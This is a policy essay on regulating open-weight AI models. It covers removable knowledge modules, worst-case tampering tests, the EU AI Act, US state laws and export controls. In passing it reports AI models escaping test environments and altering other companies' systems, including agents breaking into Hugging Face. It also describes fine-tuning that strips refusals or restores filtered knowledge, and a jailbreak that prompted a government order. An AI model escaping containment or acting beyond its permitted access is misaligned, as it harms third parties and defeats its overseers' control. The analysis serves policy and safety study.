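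Cyberattack skills are harder to filter out because much of what they involve is ordinary programming. To find a flaw in a program, a model has to read code, notice where it could go wrong, run tools and try again after a failure. If a developer removed every text that teaches these skills, the model would no longer be a useful programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question, and the methods so far give little reason to expect that filtering will work.

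OpenAI's own tests suggest how general these skills are. The company trained gpt-oss on 264 hacking exercises, and its scores hardly changed. Most of the remaining failures came from managing time badly, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too early, not from a lack of security knowledge. A later model that is better at ordinary long tasks would make fewer of these mistakes, even without more training on hacking. Epoch AI's finding that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks fits this explanation, since the fixes show where the flaws are.

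A developer could still leave collections of ready-made attack code out of the training data. That might limit a weak model that can only copy such code, but probably not one that can write it itself. Defenders would lose the same material.

### Modules that the developer can remove

Filtering withholds knowledge from every user of the model, including the vaccine researchers the developer would like to serve. The developer could train a second, unfiltered model for them, but training a leading model twice is extremely expensive. Roland and colleagues, in a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, try to produce both versions in one training run.

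Each layer of a language model contains a block of weights that transforms the numbers passing through it. The method, called GRAM, adds a few much smaller blocks, or modules, beside the main one, with one module for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged block is

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Here h_in is the input, E₁ is the main block, and E₂ to E_N are the modules. Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it's off. When a batch of training text is about virology, the main block and the virology module both process it. The software then always updates the module, but it updates the rest of the model only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). As a result, much of what the model learns specifically about virology ends up in that module. During training on general text, the software sometimes switches on a random module so that the main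 block learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete a module before publishing the weights.

The researchers tried this on a model with 800 million weights and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for a specialised skill. The results closely matched those of separate models trained on filtered data. Filtering took five training runs to produce the five versions they wanted (one without any of the four subjects, and one for each subject), while GRAM took one. A developer that wants only two versions, a full one for approved customers and a reduced one for the public, would need about half as much training with GRAM as with filtering.

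GRAM also works better than filtering when labels are incomplete. A developer has to identify texts about virology to filter them or send them to the right module, and with trillions of tokens it will miss many. The researchers left half of the data unlabelled and measured how well the models could still predict text on the removed subjects. A score of 0.60 means that a model predicts the text as well as an ordinary one would after 60% of its training. The filtered models scored 0.85 and GRAM scored 0.60, so GRAM had removed more of the capability. The likely reason is that once a module has specialised in a subject, unlabelled texts on it mostly change that module too, although the researchers haven't confirmed this.

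Much of the 0.60 score reflects grammar and general vocabulary, which help a model predict any text, so the score can be this high even if the targeted knowledge is gone. This also makes the score hard to translate into danger, since it doesn't measure whether the model would help someone in a laboratory. The cybersecurity module has the same problem, because the researchers measured how well the model predicted papers about security and did not test whether it could break into computer systems.

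The team trained models of seven sizes, up to 5 billion weights. The larger reduced models knew less about the removed subjects and better resisted attempts to restore that knowledge. Part of this improvement may come from the test, since the team used the same small attack on every model, about half a million tokens of text. *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as much. The largest model was also small by current standards, with less than a twentieth of the weights of gpt-oss-120b.

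In Anthropic's reply to the industry letter, Amodei cited this research, which his company helped to carry out, as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the later stages of training that turn a raw model into an assistant. They also accept that no method can cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one if the two overlap heavily, so GRAM does not solve the problem with programming. The developer also still has the full model, which it must protect from theft.

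Other proposals would have the developer keep some of the model's layers on its own servers, so that nobody could run the model without connecting to them. Users would then have to wait for messages to travel back and forth, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. A developer could also, in principle, publish the weights in encrypted form, but Casper and colleagues say that existing systems can handle only models with tens of millions of weights. Neither result would be an open-weight model in the usual sense.

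### Testing the worst case before release

If a safeguard may not last, the developer needs to know how dangerous the model would be without it. To estimate this, the developer can use worst-case testing, in which it acts as an attacker and tries to make its own model as dangerous as possible before anyone else has the weights. Ordinary safety tests aren't enough because they measure the model as released.

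OpenAI tested how dangerous an attacker could make gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They removed the model's refusals, then trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises.

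OpenAI compared the version of gpt-oss it had retrained for biology with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below its "High" risk level. A model reaches that level in biology if it can give beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. On OpenAI's own four tests, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. On four tests from SecureBio, an independent biosecurity organisation, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's R1, one of the best open-weight models of the time.

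The hacking version did worse than o3 on every test. In simulated networks, it never completed an attack unless the researchers gave it hints. They estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts might be practical for someone searching published code for flaws, but would risk discovery in a live system. OpenAI concluded that the release would add little to what attackers already had, and published the weights.

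The study made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was compared with its open rivals, because OpenAI retrained only its own model and compared gpt-oss at its most dangerous with ordinary versions of the others. The study may also have missed some danger, because the training datasets were small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try to put back the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. A real attacker can also keep trying for years, using tools that didn't exist when the developer ran its tests.

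OpenAI decided that gpt-oss was acceptable partly because existing open models were nearly as capable. Such comparisons can miss a gradual build-up of risk, so Wallace and colleagues want developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk. A worst-case test therefore needs a fixed limit as well as a comparison with existing models.

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Casper and colleagues looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families released between January and October 2025. Only gpt-oss came with a report on tampering tests. The documentation for six mentioned some selection of training data for safety, and none mentioned training for tamper resistance. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) also found no public sign of rigorous testing by other leading developers, though they may have run tests without publishing the results. Özcan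 and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without comparable evaluations.

Nobody outside OpenAI had authority over its decision either. An outside auditor would need the weights to repeat the work. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access because an auditor who can only send questions to a model can't find out what fine-tuning would do to it.

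### What a regulator could ask for

A regulator can't reasonably demand a safeguard that nobody will ever remove. Casper and colleagues say that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model. At the extreme, the attacker is training a new model on top of the old one. Testing can't guarantee that a safeguard will hold either, because a different attack might succeed where the tested ones failed.

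Qi and colleagues give an example from safe-making, the TL-15 rating, which certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A regulator could ask the developer of an open-weight model for the same kind of statement. It would give the attacker's assumed skill, computing budget and training data, the methods that the testers tried, and how often they repeated each one. It would also give the dangerous ability that remained after the most successful attempt, not the average one. A number of training steps alone would not be enough, since steps vary in size and someone who already has the right text can easily run 10,000 of them.

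Unlike a safe, which each burglar has to open separately, a model's safeguard has to be removed only once, because the first person to do it can upload the result for everyone else to use for free. Only that person has to make the stated effort. This effort gives refusals almost no protection, because many hobbyists enjoy removing them. Far fewer people would collect specialist virology texts to restore what a filter has taken out, but some of them would have good reasons. A university laboratory might train a model that knows virology for its own research and share it with colleagues.

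A rating would also become outdated. Someone may invent a better attack or publish a suitable collection of texts, and the regulator can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. So the margin has to be generous at release, and the law would have to require the tests before then.

A developer could already give a regulator a meaningful figure for dangerous biology, although the evidence so far comes from small models and proxy questions. None of these methods has yet produced a figure worth certifying for cyber attacks. A developer whose model does badly in a worst-case cyber test can delay the release, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, or keep the weights private.

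## What can the law require of a developer before release?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on the developers of "general-purpose" models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can produce language, or turn text into images or video. A chess program doesn't count, even if its training passed that threshold.

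The duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even for free. Uploading weights to a public site for download counts as placing the model on the market. The developer, rather than the site hosting the weights, is then the provider, wherever the developer is based.

### What the Act excuses open-source developers from

The European Commission's *Article 53* page says providers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two requirements and from appointing a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary, because published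 weights reveal little about the training data.

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the model without payment. A research-only licence would fail, as would one that requires a separate agreement from companies with many users. The developer may check people's identities before they download the model, and may forbid some dangerous uses. But because recipients must be allowed to redistribute the model, an identity check does little to stop someone who can get a copy from one of them.

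The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from some documentation requirements because their models help research and innovation, and because publication already provides much of the transparency that the documents are for. Neither reason concerns whether someone could use the model in an attack. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which means risks specific to the most advanced models that could seriously affect public health, safety or security across the EU.

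The provider of a systemic-risk model has all the ordinary duties and, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, must also test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from theft and misuse. An open-weight developer needs to protect the weights from theft only until it publishes them. The other duties continue after release, but the developer then has much less power to carry them out.

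### The 10²⁵ threshold

The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. By the 6 × N × D rule, a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token would reach this threshold after training on about 42 trillion tokens.

A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the threshold. This can be before training starts, because developers plan large runs well in advance. The developer can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but has to supply the evidence. It can't use the model's safeguards to escape the classification, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to meet the duties that follow from it. That makes sense for open-weight models in particular, since other people may remove the safeguards.

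The meaning of "most advanced" changes as models improve. The best open models trail the best closed ones by several months, so an open-weight developer could claim that its model is not among the most advanced, even if it has every capability that worried regulators a few months earlier. The classification therefore has the same weakness as a comparison of marginal risk.

Distillation is another way to stay under the threshold. A developer must count the computing that a teacher model uses to generate private training examples, but not the computing that trained the teacher. A student model can therefore acquire much of the teacher's ability while its own total stays low. To deal with such cases, the Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it is below the threshold.

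Other critics think that the threshold now catches too many models. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models were likely to exceed it in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. A higher threshold would save some developers a lot of work, but it would also free open-weight models just below the new figure from the safety duties, unless the Commission designated them individually.

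### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Providers have had these duties since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model and restrict access to it (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

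Under *Article 93* (European Commission), the Commission can ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may hold talks with the provider first, and the Commission can make any promises from those talks binding. In September 2026, a Commission spokesman who was asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents said the Commission could use recalls "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

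The Commission has started by sending companies formal requests for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. In some requests, the Commission asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. It sent others to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which reported in October that the Commission was reviewing the replies. A request does not mean that the Commission has found a breach.

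The best time to act on an open-weight model is before publication, but it is unclear how much the Commission can do at that stage. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market. This exclusion came into question after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubted the Act covered the incident, while a Commission official argued that it could apply if a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

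The guidelines, however, treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run, and the duty to notify can apply from then. The Commission may therefore know about a powerful open-weight model months before anyone can download it. It could use that time to ask the developer what would happen if someone removed the safeguards. But the Act does not require the developer to get permission before publishing, and it is unclear whether the Commission could order a delay.

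### Recalling weights that people have copied

The Act defines "recall" and "withdrawal" only for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines recalling a system as getting it back from its users, taking it out of service or disabling it. Withdrawing a system means stopping it from reaching the market while it is in the supply chain.

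If "withdrawal" means the same for models as for other products, a developer could carry out much of one by deleting its download page, asking hosts to delete theirs and closing any service it runs. Many companies would then hesitate to build new products on the model.

A recall would mostly fail because the developer can't trace or disable the copies people have downloaded. The Commission could fine the developer for releasing the model without proper tests, but a fine for failing to retrieve those copies would be harder to justify.

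The Commission's power to order a withdrawal may still influence decisions before release. A developer that sells services in Europe has a lot to lose if it must withdraw its main product, so it has a reason to test that product carefully. The threat is much weaker for a developer that gives its weights away and earns nothing in Europe.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The EU AI Act does not specify when someone who alters another developer's model takes on a provider's duties. The European Commission says they do if the alteration significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it asks whether the alteration used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

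Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The threshold for becoming a provider is a third of that, or 10²⁵ FLOP, so a company that fine-tunes the model with 10²⁴ FLOP would not normally become one. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the systemic-risk threshold, about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still more than the company used.

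A company that used 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on the same model would exceed the substitute threshold but not the ordinary one, so, oddly, it would count as a provider only if the original developer had kept its training compute secret.

Even 10²⁴ FLOP allows a great deal of fine-tuning. It is enough to train a model that has 100 billion weights, and uses all of them for each token, on about 1.7 trillion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues used about 300 million tokens when they tried to restore the biology knowledge they had filtered out of their models. Training the larger model on that many tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than a fifty-thousandth of the Commission's one-third threshold. Removing a model's refusals can take even less compute.

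The one-third test therefore misses the alterations that matter most for dangerous capabilities. A large amount of new compute is a reasonable sign that a model has gained general ability, but restoring a suppressed ability takes little compute because the original training already provided most of what the model needs.

The Commission could still treat someone who strips out safeguards as a provider, because the one-third threshold is only a guide and the test is whether the change is significant. But its General FAQ says that modifiers become providers only if they pass the threshold. The Act also defines supply to the market as part of a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who uploads an altered model for free may fall outside the Act.

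The original developer may be responsible for modifications by others that fall below the one-third threshold. The guidelines justify the threshold partly by saying that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how a larger modification will change the risk, which suggests that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. If so, a systemic-risk assessment has to cover what a stranger could do to the weights with a modest budget, and worst-case tests like OpenAI's on gpt-oss would be close to compulsory. The guidelines don't say so directly, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

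The EU has a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the law. According to the Centre for Future Generations, the code encourages developers of open-weight models to concentrate on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that use the models, because these models are hard to monitor after release.

### California and New York

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, addressed altered models more directly. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training such a model, the developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. Before release, the developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its derivatives would enable a "critical harm", such as a weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure causing at least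 $500 million in damage. The bill would also have forbidden release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable.

Under SB 1047, the original developer remained responsible for derivatives that other people had fine-tuned, unless the modifier had spent more than $10 million and used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. For a model just over the bill's main threshold, this compute limit is close to the EU's one-third. But SB 1047 explicitly required the original developer to consider modifications below these limits, which the EU guidelines only imply.

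Open-source developers objected that they could not shut down copies on other people's computers or predict what strangers would do with them. Legislators met the first objection by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled. The second was harder to meet without giving up the purpose of the bill. A duty of reasonable care does not require a developer to prevent all misuse, but a developer could not know in advance what a court would consider reasonable, so keeping the weights private would often have been the safest course.

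Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered models based on their cost and size, and so could leave out smaller models that were just as dangerous.

A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure and keeps the 10²⁶ threshold. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and smaller developers have lighter duties. All of them must report serious safety incidents. SB 53 doesn't require developers to be able to shut a model down, or let the state stop a release because a model is too dangerous. It covers open-weight models, since offering a model to others for modification or copying counts as deploying it.

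New York's RAISE Act followed a similar path. The legislature's June 2025 version would have banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. Like SB 53, it applies to both open and closed models and reserves its main duties for large companies. It takes effect in January 2027.

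The revenue limit protects small developers from heavy paperwork, but a developer's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its model is. A new company with rich investors and little revenue could release the weights of a leading model without having to publish the full safety plan.

### The federal review and its reported exclusion

The Trump administration started a voluntary safety review of AI models in 2026. It has published little about the programme, but the review apparently excludes open-weight models, according to MacCarthy (2026) in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The exclusion would cover Chinese models that American companies use and open models from American developers such as Meta. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, considers the review voluntary in name only, because the government can threaten uncooperative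 companies with export controls. Anthropic had already received an export-control order in June.

MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association. Some officials had suggested export controls and other limits on Chinese open models in response to the alleged distillation of American models. The campaigners argued that open models help new companies compete and let businesses adapt AI to their own needs. This is a good argument against a ban, but a safety test need not block the release of a harmless model.

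A more direct argument for the exclusion is that reviewers would test a model with its safeguards in place, while a criminal would use a copy without them. MacCarthy answers that people can also defeat the safeguards of closed models, through distillation or fine-tuning. His comparison understates the difference, since the developer of a closed model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close the customer's account. A better answer is for reviewers to remove the safeguards themselves and test the version a criminal would use.

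MacCarthy is more convincing about accidents, which can happen without anyone intending harm. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a set-up mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. It would be strange to require less testing of the successor just because more people will be able to run it. Cybersecurity researchers also reported that the open-weight Kimi K3 had escaped from its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems.

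A review also needs a consequence for models that fail. MacCarthy wants the government to ban them, and he rejects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey. He points out that many laws reduce harm even though they fail to stop determined criminals. That is true, but the government would have to enforce a ban on a published model through hosts and cloud providers. If the test comes before publication, only the developer has to obey.

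### Testing every sufficiently capable model

*Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the mandatory safety tests Amodei called for in Anthropic's reply to the industry letter would apply above a capability threshold and exempt smaller developers. The firm considers this the right structure because it thinks a rule based on capability is easier to justify in law than one based on openness. Its reasoning is that regulators are generally concerned with foreseeable harm, not with how a company licenses its product.

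The firm also notes that a rich company such as Anthropic can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team, and says AI companies should not set the thresholds alone. The exemption for small developers partly addresses the concern about cost, but it could conflict with the threshold. A small team might use distillation to build a model as capable as a large company's. Exempting the team would leave a dangerous model untested, but without an exemption the team would have to pay for tests it may not be able to afford. A government could avoid this conflict by using a cheap first test to find the few small developers who need a full one, and then paying for their full tests.

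A capability threshold also needs a test that measures the relevant capability. A compute threshold is crude, but a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts. Capability becomes clear only after much of the training is over, and test results depend on how hard the testers try. A developer might also stop testing once it had a result below the threshold, so the law would have to specify who runs the test.

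The Centre for Future Generations proposes linking the results to how widely a developer may share a model. Developers would publish the weights only if they had credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and would restrict access to more dangerous models. If a government enforced this, it would amount to a licensing system in which the developer has to justify the release beforehand, whereas under the EU Act the Commission has to find a reason to intervene.

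### Foreign developers and anonymous modifiers

All these rules work best on a company with offices, customers and money in the country that makes them. They have much less effect on a foreign developer with no such ties, or on an unknown person who uploads an altered model.

| Legal tool | Foreign developer | Anonymous modifier |
|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | Can close the local market to an unlicensed model, but can't prevent publication abroad | No effect unless the authorities identify the person |
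| Mandatory testing | Works if the developer wants to sell locally | No effect on the person, but an earlier test of the original can cover likely alterations |
| Disclosure | Gives local customers and regulators information if the developer complies | The person is unlikely to comply |
| Liability | Can reach local assets, or sometimes assets in countries that enforce the judgment | A victim has to find the person, who may have little money |

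A government can influence foreign companies mainly by controlling access to its market. MacCarthy wants the United States to make safety tests a condition of access for every model, and to use this condition as leverage in talks with China. It could influence a Chinese company that sells services to Americans, but a company that only gives its weights away would lose less from being shut out.

A foreign developer can also stay out of a market. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it can exclude the EU by stating clearly that its model may not be used there. If a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's legal duties. Regulators can then act against that company, but it did not train the model, so it had no chance to filter the training data and may not know what was in it. It can still test the finished weights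 and decline to use them.

Private licence terms are even less reliable. The Centre for Future Generations notes that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although the licence forbade it. To enforce the terms, a developer would have to discover the breach and find a court with jurisdiction over the offender.

With liability, a government doesn't have to specify the right safeguards in advance. If courts make developers pay for harm they could have foreseen, developers have a reason to look for problems that no regulator has thought of. But Mishcon de Reya says there is no precedent on whether a developer is negligent if its open-weight model later enables a large attack. A victim would also have to show that the model made a difference, which is hard if the attacker used several models and left no logs. Even a successful claim might cover little of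 the loss, since a pandemic could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for.

A law can still deal with anonymous modifiers indirectly, by requiring the original developer to plan for them. The developer is easy to identify and has the weights before anyone else. SB 1047 would have imposed this duty, and the EU Act may do so if the Commission reads its guidelines broadly. Developers could meet the duty more easily for dangerous biology than for cyber skills. A strict duty covering cyber skills could leave the developer of a very capable model with little choice but to keep the weights private.

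## Can a government stop weights from spreading?

Pre-release duties do nothing about a model that is already on the internet, and little about a foreign developer who ignores them. To limit such a model, a government has to interfere with its movement across a border, through a host, or onto users' machines. In the United States the obvious tool is export control, which requires a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to particular countries or people. But American export law deliberately leaves a large gap for open-weight models.

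### The exemption for published information

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports under the Export Administration Regulations. These cover software and technical knowledge as well as physical goods, but the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, points out that they exclude anything "published". Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, explains that information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on, for example in a library, at an open conference or online. Exporting published material therefore requires no licence that BIS could refuse.

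The exemption depends on how freely people may share something, not on how dangerous it is. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy and redistribute the files, so it easily qualifies. A developer who vets every applicant and forbids them to pass the weights on may not qualify, because weights that recipients can't share aren't legally published. This more cautious release can therefore fall under export controls that don't apply to GLM-5.2.

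According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the exemption does not apply to some published encryption software or to firearm-production files posted on the internet. BIS counts posting encryption software where people abroad can reach it as an export, unless the person who posts it takes adequate precautions against unauthorised transfer.

BIS could try to write a similar exception for dangerous weights. The firearm files are the closer precedent because their harm also comes from what a stranger does with a download. An exception would bind American developers and probably American hosts, but it would not stop a Chinese developer from uploading a model to a server in China. It would also raise the same free-speech problem as the encryption rules of the 1990s.

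### A control on weights that never took hold

BIS wrote a rule for model weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, which dealt mainly with chips, and it put the weights of the most advanced models in a new category, ECCN 4E091. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, the category covered models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, had taken at least 10²⁶ operations. BIS thought that no existing model had reached that threshold but that the best ones soon would. Sending such weights to any country required a licence, which BIS would normally refuse for countries outside a short list of allies.

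The rule didn't cover published weights because the regulations as a whole don't apply to them. It also excluded two kinds of closed model. The first was an open-weight model that a company had trained further and kept private, which needed no licence as long as the extra training took no more than 10²⁵ operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher. The second was any closed model less powerful than the most powerful published one, measured by training operations.

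Suppose the largest open-weight model had been trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. A closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would be above the threshold but could be exported without a licence, while one trained with 4 × 10²⁶ would need a licence. If a Chinese company then published the weights of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁶, neither closed model would need one. This makes some sense, since it is pointless to restrict a model weaker than one everyone can download. But training compute is a crude measure of ability, so a large, badly trained open model could have exempted a much better closed one. Any developer in the world could also have loosened an American security rule by publishing a model trained with enough compute.

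AGORA's archived copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), shows that it covered closed weights trained in foreign data centres that used certain American-controlled chips, as well as fine-tuned or compressed versions of those weights. Under the rule, a cloud provider that helped a company from outside the allied countries train such a model might be aiding a violation if the company later exported the weights without a licence, so the provider should ask about the company's plans first.

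In May 2025, when companies were due to start complying with the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* explains that the "rescission" consisted of a press release and an instruction to officials, so the text stayed in the federal regulations. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement was itself a rule and that BIS should have submitted it to Congress.

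BIS removed the category in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The United States therefore no longer has an export category specifically for model weights, open or closed. The government can still restrict a single company by letter, as it did in June 2026.

### The order of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June, and by Friday evening nobody could use it. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a Commerce Department letter requiring a licence for foreign persons' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is-informed" letter, which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence for something the general rules don't clearly cover. According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, the order came about because an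 Amazon researcher found a jailbreak, a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the government.

Anthropic disputed that there was much danger. It said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. According to the company, the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. The government did not publish its evidence, so outsiders could not check either side's claims.

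The legal basis was also new. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown published on Mondaq, the letter relied on two powers. One lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence if an item might end up with the military-intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. But the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Danes.

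The weights had also stayed on Anthropic's computers, where customers sent requests and got answers back. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. This suggests that the bill's supporters thought BIS didn't already have that power. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

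The department kept pursuing the idea. Its November rule restricts remote use of advanced chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bill had still not passed. The firm finds it unclear whether BIS has authority for everything in the rule.

#### Why every customer lost access

A website's operator knows very little about its users' nationality. The operator has an email address, perhaps a payment card, and an internet address that suggests where the user is. But the order depended on who the user was, not where, so a Canadian engineer working in Ohio on a temporary visa counted as a foreign person and an American on holiday in Toronto did not.

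In export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export". Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, said in ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod* that the Biden administration had exempted most of its controls on emerging technology from this rule because it worried about the effect on business at home. The June letter applied the rule in full. Anthropic said the government was recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. To keep serving the Americans among them, Anthropic would have needed a passport or immigration papers from each one, and a way to check the staff of every company that had built Fable into its own software. It had no time to set up these checks.

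With six months' notice, the company could probably have checked documents for a good share of its users. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* soon advised developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls on users' nationality. But many Americans have no passport, and many who have one would not want to send it to an AI company to get help with routine work.

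On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted a list of "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July with additional safeguards, but in July Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions. The government had replaced a test of nationality with a list of organisations, which a company can apply quite easily by checking whether an account belongs to someone on it. A list suits a specialised model that a few hundred security teams need, but it would not work for a product that anyone may sign up for.

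A rule that depends on who the user is needs somebody who can tell users apart and turn some of them away. Anthropic had full control over access and still could not tell users apart. After an open release, nobody can do either job, and checks before the download work only until someone shares a copy. In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had put them on a file-sharing network.

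The order may also have made open-weight models more attractive. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies. A foreign business worried about this could use an open-weight model instead, since no government can switch off a file on the business's own machines. The National Law Review article says that Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text processed in mid-2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models. Low prices explain some of that share, so the figure doesn't show how many customers left American models because of the order.

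### Hosts and cloud companies

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if they apply at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoint before upload is the developer. In principle, a letter like the one in June could require an American developer to get a licence before posting a model's weights, because the weights are not yet "published". No court has ruled on such an order.

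After a model is uploaded, the government has to go through the companies that distribute it. The AI reporter Tony Peng, quoted by MacCarthy, doubts that this can work. He says weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would still download the model.

MacCarthy replies that bad actors need to get the weights from somewhere. Most people find models on a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on Amazon, Google or Microsoft servers, and all of these companies are subject to American law. A ban would drive a model underground, where it would be as unattractive to ordinary companies and users as stolen card numbers on the dark web. He compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Many countries have banned guns anyway, with good results.

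The two are partly talking about different people. A foreign intelligence service will get the file whatever Hugging Face does, and so will a competent ransomware gang, which already buys its tools on criminal markets. An angry teenager or someone with a passing interest in poisons might give up if the first page of search results leads nowhere. MacCarthy is right that this second group matters, and it may matter most in biology, where the fear is that a model will help someone who could not have managed alone. But his gun comparison is weaker than he suggests, because each gun has to be made and carried to its owner, while one surviving copy of a model can supply everybody.

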